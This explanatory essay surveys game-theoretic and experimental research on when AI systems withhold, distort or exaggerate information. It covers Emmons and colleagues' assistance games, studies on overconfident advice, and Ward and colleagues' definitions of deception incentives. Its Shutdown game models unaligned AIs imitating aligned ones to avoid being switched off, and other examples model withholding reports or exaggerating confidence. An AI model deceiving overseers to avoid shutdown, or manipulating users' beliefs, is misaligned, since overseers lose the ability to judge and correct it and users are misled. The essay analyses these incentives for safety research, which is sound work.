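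An AI can sometimes tell a person what they need for their decision and leave out the detail that would hurt them. For example, it can recommend a crime novel without naming the villain. This doesn't work in the gene example, because the person needs the same fact that they dread learning. They can still decide in advance whether they want to know. The AI must then offer that choice whatever the result is, because offering it only to carriers would reveal that they carry the gene.

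### Checking the premise on a diagram

The basic graph has a single arrow out of R, which goes to A. Checking whether that is enough for a real case takes four steps:

1. Add an arrow from R to everything else the report could affect, such as a record, another person's decision, the human's peace of mind or V itself.
2. Remove all arrows into R, and check whether A and O together block every path that remains between R and U.
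3. Add the AI's reporting policy to the graph, with an arrow to the decision of everyone who knows about it. Look for any route along the arrows from the policy to U that does not go through A.
4. Make sure that V does not lie downstream of R or A.

Step 2 removes the arrows into R because the premise is about setting the report by intervention. The engineer's paperwork fails this step because a path runs from the report to the payoff through the record, and the bank run fails it because a path runs through the other depositors. The rival firm appears only in step 3, since it reacts to the policy without seeing any report. The engineer's question about customers passes steps 2 and 3 but fails step 4.

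An open path in step 2 shows that a side effect is possible but not how large it is. The engineer loses 8 to paperwork when the report is switched, which limits how much they can lose from a truthful policy. With the 90% test, the engineer loses only 1.1 from a truthful policy compared with silence.

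## When an AI with the human's own goals should still withhold or distort

The repaired theorem also assumes that the report can include everything that matters and that the human makes the best possible use of it. But reports are often limited to a list, a warning light or a single word, and people misjudge probabilities. When either assumption fails, an AI with exactly the human's goals may serve them better by withholding or overstating something.

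### An assistant that shares the human's goal

Emmons and colleagues study such an AI in a partially observable assistance game. A human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but each sees only part of the situation, and only the human knows the human's preferences. Over one or more rounds, each player's actions can change the situation, the reward and what the other player sees next. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair gives a higher average reward. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, and because the reward is shared, an AI that hides something as part of an optimal pair does so for the human's benefit.

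An AI's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the situation and the immediate reward but shown the human more. "More" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so what the human sees is a garbling of what the other action would have shown them.

An AI that shares the human's goals often does best by being open. In one example, an AI tries to install software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the AI first turns on logging, the human runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. The AI's best policy is therefore to reveal its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this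 with AIs that learn from human ratings, which earlier work found have an incentive to hide error messages.

Their Theorem 4.2 shows that in every game where the AI has no private information, meaning that the human's observations always determine the AI's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never takes an interfering action. The proof takes an optimal pair in which the AI does interfere and replaces the interfering action with one that has the same effects on the situation and the reward but shows the human more. The human can imitate the interference by adding the same noise or ignoring the same details, and then act exactly as before, so the new pair earns as much as the old one. This works only if the human knows when the AI would have interfered, and an AI with private information may decide that on grounds the human can't see.

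### A shorter list can tell the human more

Suppose a human asks an AI which versions of a software package they can install. Of ten versions, some are available and some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The human gets a list of the available versions, and the AI sees which versions are compatible. The AI can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. The human then picks a version, and both get a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. At least one version always qualifies.

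If the AI leaves the list alone, the human has to guess which of the available versions is compatible. Emmons and colleagues assume every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, and the guess succeeds about 53% of the time. If the AI removes all the incompatible versions, every version left on the list works, so the human always gets a payoff of 1. Removing a version is an interfering action, because the AI could have left it in without penalty. Yet in every optimal policy pair for this game, the AI takes such actions.

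Neither list is a garbling of the other. The shorter one no longer shows which incompatible versions are available, but the human doesn't need to know that. If V is the set of compatible versions, shortening the list is a truthful policy in Ward and colleagues' sense, because a human who also saw V would do no better. Showing the full list is not a truthful policy, since seeing V would raise the human's average from 0.53 to 1. But if the list is presented as showing every available version, the AI that shortens it is making a false statement. Unlike with inverted reports, the human doesn't have to know the code, because someone who takes the shorter list at face value and picks any version on it will choose correctly.

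The AI wouldn't need to remove anything if it could tell the human which versions are compatible. More generally, Theorem 4.5 shows that if the AI has an unlimited channel to the human, some optimal policy pair has no interfering actions. In the proof, the AI sends everything it has observed, so the human knows when it would have interfered, and the rest is the same as in the earlier proof. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to still matter in practice, even where an AI can send text messages, because reading takes time and effort and the two sides don't always understand each other.

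Judging single actions also ignores what the human can infer from the AI's policy. Someone who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the list which versions are compatible. So Emmons and colleagues also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if, in some round, the AI could have followed another rule that had the same effects on the situation and the reward but gave strictly more information to a human who knows the rule. Removing the incompatible versions is not interference in this sense.

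By Theorem 4.7, every game has an optimal pair in which the AI's policy does not interfere. The proof again relies on the human's ability to imitate a poorer signal when given a richer one. There can be infinitely many policies, so repeatedly switching to a more informative one might never end. The proof instead takes, for each round, an optimal policy that leaves the human with the least uncertainty on average. Any more informative policy would also be optimal, because the human could imitate the poorer signal and earn just as much. But it would leave the human with less uncertainty, which is impossible because the chosen policy already leaves the least of any optimal policy.

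| What the AI knows and can send | Optimal pair without interfering actions? | Optimal pair without an interfering policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the human doesn't know | Always exists | Always exists |
| Private information, no extra channel | May not exist | Always exists |
| Private information, unlimited channel | Always exists | Always exists |

A policy can be as informative as possible even if it overwrites everything the human would have seen. Suppose a faulty thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An AI with better evidence could replace each reading with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement, considered alone, interferes with what the human sees, but the human ends up knowing more about the weather.

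### Hiding things from someone who knows the policy

A human who knows the AI's policy can form calibrated probabilities even when the AI interferes. Events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove this (Proposition 2.2) by treating the AI as part of the human's surroundings. An AI with a fixed, known policy is like an instrument with known error rates, so the human can calculate how likely each possible state is from everything they have observed. Interference makes such a human less certain but doesn't bias their beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception.

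The policy can also change over time if the human knows the starting policy and the rule by which it changes. The human can even be unsure which policy the AI is following, as long as they assign correct probabilities to the possible ones.

A human who doesn't know the AI's policy can misread the shortened list. If version 5 is missing, someone who takes the list at face value thinks it is unavailable, while someone who knows the policy realizes it could instead be incompatible. This mistake does no harm in the game, but it could if the person later needed version 5 for another machine.

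An AI may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers for a small job, and the AI will later choose one for a bigger job. The human strongly prefers either graphics machines or ordinary ones, but the AI doesn't know which. The human also has a weak preference between two processor brands. If both computers are ordinary, the human's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. The AI could make one of the computers look like a graphics machine and see which one the human picks.

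The human would then get their preferred brand only half the time, which lowers their payoff by 0.5 on average. But the AI would know what to choose for the bigger job, where the right type of machine is worth 10 and the wrong type 0. If the two preferences are equally likely, knowing the right type raises the average payoff by 5. This trick interferes both as an action and as a policy. It is useful because the human simply picks the better computer for the job at hand. In principle, the human could instead use the choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics", but the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand. Interference is also unnecessary if they can send each other messages.

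### When the human makes mistakes

A common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better acts more often:

P(a) = exp(β · E[U | a]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′])

The sum runs over all available acts a′. When β is 0, the human chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best act. They often make mistakes when two acts are almost equally good, but rarely when one is much better.

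Emmons and colleagues apply this to a human who must choose one of two settings for a command. One setting is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The AI can show the human a full manual, which gives both values, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting. A human who never made mistakes would average 4 with either document.

Suppose β is 1. With the summary, the human always chooses between an expected 4 and 0, errs 1.8% of the time and averages about 3.93. With the manual, the human almost never errs when 7 is at stake, but errs 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake, and averages about 3.86. The summary prevents most of the mistakes but adds little utility, because each mistake it prevents would have lost only 1.

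Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length plays no part in the calculation. The human does worse with the manual only because it sometimes reveals that the choice hardly matters. The result also depends on how error-prone the human is:

| β | Average with the full manual | Average with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
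| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The summary is better than the manual once β reaches about 0.8, but never by more than 0.09. At lower β, the manual can be better by as much as 0.34, because a very error-prone human benefits from learning that 7 is at stake. An AI that overestimates the human's reliability could therefore lose several times what it hoped to gain by showing the summary.

Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the human's expected utility in a single decision if β is small enough. If β is large enough, information that shows only how much better the best act is, without changing which act is best, lowers that utility. (The printed statement of this result has its inequality reversed, but the proof supports this direction.) Their Proposition 6.3 shows that for every positive β there is a game in which the AI's best policy interferes, even though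 neither player has private information. Doubling β has the same effect on the human's choices as doubling all the rewards, so the example can be adapted to any β by changing the values of the settings.

### Hiding products from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game that combines private information with human error. Each of five products has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product's value is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product, while the AI sees the second attribute of some of them. The AI can't tell the human what it sees, but it can hide products. The human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, considering only the first attribute. If the AI hides a given number of products, it does best to hide those with the lowest second attributes, counting each second attribute it can't see as 0.5.

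The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting. In one set of simulations, the AI saw the second attributes of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When β was 0.01, the human chose almost at random, and the AI did best by hiding four of the five products. It then effectively made the choice itself, even though it knew less than the human. For more reliable humans, hiding so many products wasted too much of what the human knew. At the two extremes, the averages can be worked out exactly:

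| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the other set, the researchers varied how many second attributes the AI could see, from none to all five. When it saw none, hiding products only lowered the reward. The benefit of hiding products grew as the AI saw more. If the AI sees all five and the human always picks the best-looking product, hiding two or three gives the highest average reward, about 1.42. Hiding products only partly makes up for not telling the human what the AI knows. If the AI could tell the human all five numbers and the human used them well, the average would be about 1.48.

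### Advice that overstates its confidence

These models assume a particular kind of human error. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, instead estimated from data how people respond to advice, then distorted the advice to fit those responses. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, recognize a US city from a photograph, detect sarcasm in online comments, or judge someone's income from census data. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then change their response. The advice was the average response of earlier participants, standing in for an AI.

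In the first round, people changed their response about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would change their response and by how much, then used it to find the confidence display that should lead to the best final answers. The resulting rule never changed which answer the advice favored, but it made the advice look more confident than it was, even when the original advice barely favored one answer.

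The researchers then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks in the UK, with 50 people each. Accuracy with exaggerated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for the paintings, 1.7 for the cities and 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant for the US and UK data combined (p = 0.009).

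In every task the advice was more accurate than people were on their own, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have helped. For the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time. Unaided people averaged 64%, and people who saw the original advice averaged only about 76%, though they could have reached 90% by copying it. The benefit was also larger in the two tasks where the advice was most accurate.

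Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. Participants received no feedback on whether individual answers were right, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. The study also didn't test experts or examine how people adapt to an AI over time.

### What people do with accurate probabilities

Larger experiments have since tested how people use calibrated advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They could also search the web.

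When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added information. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They trusted their own judgment too much. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true.

An AI that withholds part of what it knows has to lump different cases together. For example, it could say "50%" both when it thinks the probability is 30% and when it thinks it is 70%. If the two cases are equally common, "50%" is still calibrated. Lumping them together helps only if people are more accurate after hearing "50%" than they are on average after hearing "30%" or "70%". Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of this anywhere on the scale. When people make the decision, the best policy was therefore to show them the AI's exact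 probability. A second experiment with 2,000 people compared five policies directly:

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, knowing only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide, seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; otherwise people decide, seeing its exact probability | 74.9% |
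| The AI decides when confident; otherwise people decide without its prediction | 74.7% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Reporting three levels worked as well as reporting exact probabilities, so a report can leave out much of the detail with little loss and still be accurate.

One reason to withhold information is that people may put in less effort when the AI's advice is confident. In the first experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this was not enough to make withholding worthwhile. The effect may be large enough in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people put in so much less effort when given more precise AI information that they did better with a less precise AI. They also cite one by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people knew nothing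 that the AI didn't, and a simple recommendation worked better than exact probabilities.

An overlapping team, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that accurate information can even do harm. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the combined judgment of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the patients' clinical histories, which the AI hadn't seen, did improve their accuracy.

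The data best fit a model in which radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI too little weight, and they treat its prediction as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight can't alone make its information harmful, because people who move in the right direction, but not far enough, change their decision only when the evidence calls for it. Counting the same evidence twice can push people too far.

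The engineer could make the same mistake. Suppose that 20 updates in 100 are faulty and the engineer's test is right 60% of the time. Of the updates that fail the test, 27% are faulty. This is below one third, so the engineer should ship all the updates, for an average of 4. Now suppose an AI truthfully reports what its own data indicate, but its data always agree with the test. An engineer who treats the report as independent evidence will put the probability of a fault at 36% when both the test and the report indicate one, and will hold those updates. The average then falls to 3.2, so the engineer would have been better off without the AI's honest report.

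### Exaggerate or explain

If people predictably give an AI's reports too little weight, the AI can correct for this by exaggerating. Suppose the AI thinks an update has a 75% chance of being sound. The engineer should ship it, for an expected gain of 2.5, but treats 75% as if it were 63% and holds the update. If the AI says "90%" instead, the engineer treats that as 75% and ships.

The same exaggeration would harm a colleague who takes probabilities at face value. If the AI reported a 60% chance that an update is sound as 69%, the colleague would ship the update, although the expected payoff is −2. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their approach requires an accurate model of its users and would have to allow for errors in that model. They used one rule for everyone, so their results show only that the rule helped on average.

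The correction may also stop working once people notice it. Engineers who keep records would find that updates rated "90%" are sound only 75% of the time. If they adjusted for this, they would read "90%" as 75% and underreact as before. They might also stop trusting the AI's other reports. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues warned that the benefit of policies that exaggerate may wear off in this way. Neither they nor Vodrahalli and colleagues tested how quickly this would happen.

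An AI can address the same errors truthfully, but displaying its confidence may not be enough. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people an income-prediction task like the one in the exaggeration study. People who saw the AI's calibrated confidence followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who saw only its predictions, but they also rejected more of its right ones and were no more accurate overall.

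The researchers then tried to correct people's confidence in themselves. Two methods worked: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, and giving them feedback on how often they had been right. People found the first more demanding. In a further study with AI advice, Ma and colleagues found that correcting people's self-confidence made them more accurate and less likely to reject good advice, but they were just as likely to follow bad advice.

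Another approach is to tell people where the AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested such descriptions on three tasks, using a simulated AI that was 90% accurate overall but much worse on certain kinds of cases. According to Ma and colleagues, the descriptions helped people recognize the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

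Neither of these would necessarily stop people from counting the same evidence twice. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the fact-checking and radiology studies, suggested two remedies in an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. People could learn to combine probabilities better, which Moehring considers hard, or developers could train AIs to focus on information that people aren't already using.

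The evidence that exaggeration works comes from short experiments in which the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. They suggest that distorted advice can raise accuracy under those conditions, but they don't establish that distortion is necessary, because none of them compared exaggeration with training or better explanations on the same task. The case for truthful alternatives is also incomplete, since the radiologists received instructions, fifty worked examples and an explanation that the AI used only the X-ray, and still misused its predictions.

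If people can't use a prediction well, the AI can also leave them to decide alone, or openly take over the decision. In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the physician Eric Topol were calling for the roles of AI and radiologists to be clearly separated. An AI that hides four products out of five, or exaggerates until people always follow it, also takes over the decision, but without telling them.

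Openly dividing the work requires people to accept that an AI will make some of the decisions. Its benefit also depends on how much people can still contribute. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still leave a substantial share of the statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

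## Truthful policies and the incentive to deceive in equilibrium

An AI that shares the human's goals withholds information only when that helps the human, but an AI with other goals may withhold or distort information because it gains from the human's mistake. Ward and colleagues wanted to identify the second kind of case from the structure of a game, without looking inside the AI. They define incentives to influence, to signal and to deceive, with each definition building on the one before. All three are relative to a particular Nash equilibrium, so they depend on what the human does as well as on the AI's objective.

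### Why the Shutdown game has no truthful equilibrium

In the Shutdown game, the AI helps humans (R = 1) or doesn't (R = −1), and the human, whose utility is V × A, then leaves it on (A = 1) or shuts it down (A = −1). Aligned AIs (V = 1) and unaligned ones (V = −1) are equally common. The AI's own utility is

V × R + 10 × A

An aligned AI therefore gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Both also gain 10 if the human leaves them on and lose 10 if the human shuts them down. Suppose the human leaves on every AI that helps and shuts down the rest.

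| AI's type | Helps and stays on | Doesn't help and goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 11 | −11 |
| Unaligned | 9 | −9 |

Aligned and misaligned AIs both do better by helping. But if every AI helps, the human learns nothing from it, and the odds of alignment stay even. Leaving the AI on is then as good as shutting it down, so the human has no reason to change policy either. In this equilibrium, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. The AI's average payoff is 10 and the human's is 0. If AIs helped only when aligned, both would average 1.

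No equilibrium can fully reveal the AI's type. If the two types always gave different signals, the human would shut down every AI that gave the unaligned signal. An unaligned AI could then switch to the aligned signal, gaining 20 from staying on and losing at most 2 from the change in its behavior.

Partly revealing equilibria also fail. If helping were more common among aligned AIs than among unaligned ones, the human would shut down every AI that didn't help, and then all AIs would help. If it were more common among unaligned AIs, the human would shut down the helpers, and then none would help. If the same fraction of each type helped, but not all or none, both types would have to be indifferent about helping, which is impossible because their own tastes are opposed. So in every equilibrium all AIs give the same signal, and the human gets 0 on average.

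The conflict comes from the size of the shutdown term. If staying on were worth less than 1 to the AI, rather than 10, each type would act on its own preference about helping, regardless of what the human did, and the truthful policy would be the only equilibrium.

### From influence to deception

The definitions compare the equilibrium with two imaginary situations. In one, the AI follows a policy that doesn't maximise its utility. In the other, the human sees V before acting, as in the definition of a truthful policy.

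- **Influence.** The AI has an incentive to influence the human's act if it has some other policy that is not a best response to the human's, and that would change how the human acts, whichever best response to it the human chose.
- **Signalling.** The AI has an incentive to signal V if it has an incentive to influence the human's act, but would have none in any equilibrium of the game in which the human sees V.
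- **Deception.** The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about V if it has an incentive to signal V, and the human acts differently in equilibrium than they would if they saw V.

If π is the AI's equilibrium policy and σ the human's, the last clause requires that

A(π, σ) ≠ A^V(π, σ^V)

for every best response σ^V that the human could make to π after seeing V.

In the Shutdown game, helping only when aligned is not a best response for the AI, because it would average 1 instead of 10, and the human would respond by shutting down half of all AIs instead of none. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human. This incentive would disappear if the human could see the AI's type, because they would then leave on the aligned AIs and shut down the others whatever the AI did. The AI therefore has an incentive to signal. It also has an incentive to deceive, since the human never shuts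 down an AI in equilibrium but would shut some down if they saw their types.

"Signal" has an unusual meaning here. The AI's help contains no information about its type, but Ward and colleagues point out that an incentive to keep information from someone also counts as an incentive to signal.

The paper proves three results about these incentives. By Proposition 1, nobody has an incentive to signal V to a human who already sees it before every decision. The game in which this human sees V is the game they are already in, so a signalling incentive would require the AI to both have and lack an incentive to influence them in the same equilibrium, which is impossible. If an engineer has a perfect test for faults, the AI therefore has no incentive to deceive them about faults, even if every report is a lie.

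By Proposition 2, an AI whose equilibrium policy is truthful has no incentive to deceive. This follows directly from the definitions, because under a truthful policy the human acts as if they had seen V.

Theorem 1 adds a converse for games with one AI and one human. If the AI has an incentive to signal V, it has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. This is because the human would gain by seeing V when the policy is untruthful. The same acts would give the same utility, so any best response to seeing V must lead to different acts. So whenever the AI has an incentive to deceive in these games, the human is strictly worse off than if they saw V.

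### What a third player changes

Suppose an AI with the same payoffs as the engineer tells a manager truthfully whether each update is faulty. The manager can forward the report or file it, and gets the same payoff either way. In one equilibrium, the manager forwards every report, and the engineer ships the sound updates, holds the faulty ones and gets an average payoff of 7. The AI has an incentive to signal, since sending the same report every time would change what the engineer does and lower the average to 1. It has no incentive to deceive, because the engineer already acts as they would if they could see which updates were faulty.

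Yet the AI's policy is not truthful under Ward and colleagues' definition. A truthful policy must inform the engineer whichever best responses the other players choose, and one of the manager's best responses is to file the report, which leaves the engineer uninformed. So Theorem 1 fails here, because the AI has an incentive to signal and its policy is untruthful, but it has no incentive to deceive. Proposition 2 still holds with any number of players.

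The requirement makes sense if the aim is to guarantee that the engineer learns the truth. It is less suited to judging the AI, which did everything it could in this example.

### A precise answer that nobody can read

In SmartVault, the game behind the diamond example, the diamond has a 50% chance of being in the vault. The AI gets 1 for giving the precise prediction, which the human can't interpret, and 0 for using plain words. The human gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

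In every equilibrium the AI gives the precise prediction and the human averages 0.5. If the AI stated the truth in plain words, it would get 0 and the human would always guess correctly, so this policy is not a best response. It would also change the human's guesses, but not if the human saw the diamond's location. By the definitions, the AI therefore has an incentive to deceive in every equilibrium.

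Many people would hesitate to call this deception, since the AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance. Everitt and colleagues' concept of an *instrumental control incentive* separates this case from those where the AI does gain. An AI has such an incentive over a variable if changing that variable, through its decision, would change its own utility while everything else about the decision stayed the same. This requires a path in the graph that follows the arrows from the AI's decision through the variable to the AI's utility.

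The Shutdown game has this path. In the equilibrium described above, an unaligned AI that helps gets 9, but it would get −11 if it helped and the human reacted as if it hadn't. In the SmartVault game, no arrow leads from the human's guess to the AI's utility, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive over the guess. Ward and colleagues' incentive to influence is closer to an "impact incentive", a term that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses for the variables an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise".

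The distinction affects what a developer should change. In the SmartVault game, giving the AI a reward of 2 for a true answer in plain words would be enough to make it inform the human. In the Shutdown game, the developer would have to change how much the AI gains from the human's decision. The first remedy assumes that whoever rewards the AI can tell which answers are true, but the SmartVault example comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where they often can't. Friedl and colleagues treat the risk that an AI learns to give the answer its evaluator would give as separate from incentives to deceive, because that risk also affects otherwise harmless AIs.

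### Revealing a document the AI has not read

In the third game, an AI can pass on or withhold an intelligence report it hasn't read. With probability p, the report predicts an incoming nuclear attack. The human gets 1 for launching a strike when the report predicts an attack, or for not launching when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 1 if the human doesn't launch and −1 if the human does.

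If the human receives the report, they act on it and always get 1, while the AI averages 1 − 2p. Without the report, they act on the prior probability and launch if p is above one half.

| p | AI reveals: AI's average | AI reveals: human's average | AI withholds: AI's average | AI withholds: human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When p is 0.75, the AI reveals the report because this might prevent a launch. It has an incentive to signal but none to deceive. When p is 0.25, the human won't launch without further news, so the AI withholds the report and has an incentive to deceive. The AI has the same objective in both cases, but the human's prior is different.

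Ward and colleagues say this behavior occurs in any equilibrium, but a plain Nash equilibrium also allows other behavior. When p is 0.25, the human could plan to launch whenever no report arrives. The AI would then reveal the report, and the human would never have to carry out the plan. When p is 0.75, the human could plan to launch whatever a report says. Every policy would then give the AI −1, so every policy, including withholding the report, would be a best response. The AI would therefore have no incentive to influence, signal or deceive, but the human would still average only 0.5.

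### Refining the equilibrium

Both plans would be a mistake if the human ever had to follow them. Game theorists have several methods for excluding such equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends two of these methods to the diagrams that Ward and co-authors use. *Subgame perfection* excludes threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. *Trembling-hand perfection* requires each player's policy to remain a best response when the others make small mistakes.

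In the intelligence-report game, trembling-hand perfection is enough to rule out every equilibrium except those in the table. If the AI sometimes withheld the report by mistake when p is 0.25, a human who received nothing would do best not to launch. If it sometimes revealed the report by mistake when p is 0.75, a human who read that no attack was coming would also do best not to launch.

The Shutdown game also has other equilibria. In one, the human shuts down the AIs that help and leaves on those that don't, so no AI helps. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't exclude this equilibrium, because unaligned AIs might be more likely than aligned ones to help by mistake. But in every equilibrium of this game, the human gets 0 on average and the AI has an incentive to deceive.

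The equilibria of a larger game may differ more. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) analyses a deterrence game in which one side sends a message about its military capabilities, and finds eight Nash equilibria. In one of them, the sender is explicit when its capabilities are strong and vague when they are not. For games with several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues (2023) suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in *any* outcome that is rational by one's chosen standard. That would be the cautious question for a developer who can't predict which equilibrium an AI and its users will settle into.

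Ward and colleagues acknowledge that games like theirs often have many equilibria. They planned to pick out the more rational ones using subgame perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires players to update their beliefs by the rules of probability wherever possible.

### Where the human loses but there is no deception incentive

Refinements can't fix every problem with the definitions. Suppose again that 30% of updates are faulty and the AI gets 1 whenever the engineer ships. In one equilibrium, the AI always reports "sound" and the engineer always ships, averaging 1. Whether the AI has an incentive to deceive depends on what the engineer would do after hearing "faulty", a report the AI never makes in this equilibrium.

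If the engineer would hold the update, truthful reports would lower the AI's average from 1 to 0.7, so they are not a best response and the AI has an incentive to deceive. If the engineer would ship anyway, the report makes no difference to the AI, so it has no such incentive. Either reaction can be sensible, depending on which updates the engineer thinks the AI would call "faulty" by mistake. Trembling-hand perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium allow both. The same lie, with the same result for the engineer, therefore counts as incentivised deception in one equilibrium but not in the other.

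If 40% of updates are faulty, there is no deception incentive in any equilibrium. If the engineer trusted the reports and shipped whenever the AI said "sound", the AI would say it every time. The engineer knows this, and shipping without information now has an expected payoff of −2, so the engineer holds every update and gets 0. No report can change that decision, so all of the AI's policies give it the same payoff and it gains nothing by lying. Both are worse off than if the AI reported truthfully and the engineer trusted it, in which case the engineer would average 6 and the AI 0.6.

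Deception can also fall outside the definitions if the AI has a second way to influence the human. Suppose again that 30% of updates are faulty, and that the engineer is liable for an extra loss of 15 if they ship after a "faulty" report, whether or not the update is faulty. The engineer then always holds the update after a "faulty" report. The AI reports "sound" every time, and the engineer ships every update and averages 1, compared with 7 under truthful reports.

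But an engineer who saw the faults would still react to the AI's reports, because shipping even a sound update would lose 5 after a "faulty" report. The AI would still have an incentive to influence the engineer, so by definition it has no incentive to signal and none to deceive. Ward and colleagues included this condition so that signalling would cover only influence through V. They say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs.

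### Deception without belief or intention

Ward and colleagues wrote the definitions in terms of acts and utilities alone because it is contentious whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intentions for the same reason, and compares this to research on deception in animals. Its working definition is somewhat narrower, since it requires a misrepresentation that can affect what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and the AI at the vault misrepresents nothing.

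*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the opposing view that deception can't be understood without beliefs. It argues that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, and that the main worry about deceptive AI is systems that deceive strategically. Its notion of belief is fairly undemanding, since an AI can count as having beliefs if attributing them to it helps predict what it does. Even so, the paper finds beliefs hard to attribute to language models, because the models' beliefs are less stable and much more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

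*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that behavior alone can be misleading evidence of deception. For example, a program could toss one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it would announce that it will make the trade and not admit it. Nothing in the program selects this combination for its effect on the user, even though it looks like deceit.

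Ward and co-authors' definitions handle this case well, since a program without an objective has no best responses and so no incentives. They handle Shkolnikov's second distinction, between favoring a false answer and favoring it because it misleads, less well. A trader can protect its gains by denying a trade it made, but it gains nothing by confessing to a trade it never made. If a model favors the falsehood only in the first case, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to its preference.

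The same comparison distinguishes the Shutdown game from the SmartVault game. In the Shutdown game, an unaligned AI stops imitating an aligned one if staying on becomes worth less than 1 to it. In the SmartVault game, the AI gains nothing from the human's mistake, so there is no gain to remove.

In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behavior arose without the mechanism that researchers might infer from it. Shkolnikov's other experiments gave evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Ward and co-authors make a similar comparison when they let the human see V, but they look at the human's acts instead of the model's preferences.

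Ward and colleagues accept that many philosophers consider deceit intentional. They suggest that later work could call deception intentional when the AI has a control incentive over the human's act, and unintentional when the influence is a side effect. Deception would then be intentional in the Shutdown game and unintentional in the SmartVault game. Foxabbott and colleagues' later diagrams could also help, since they represent what each player believes about the game and about the other players.

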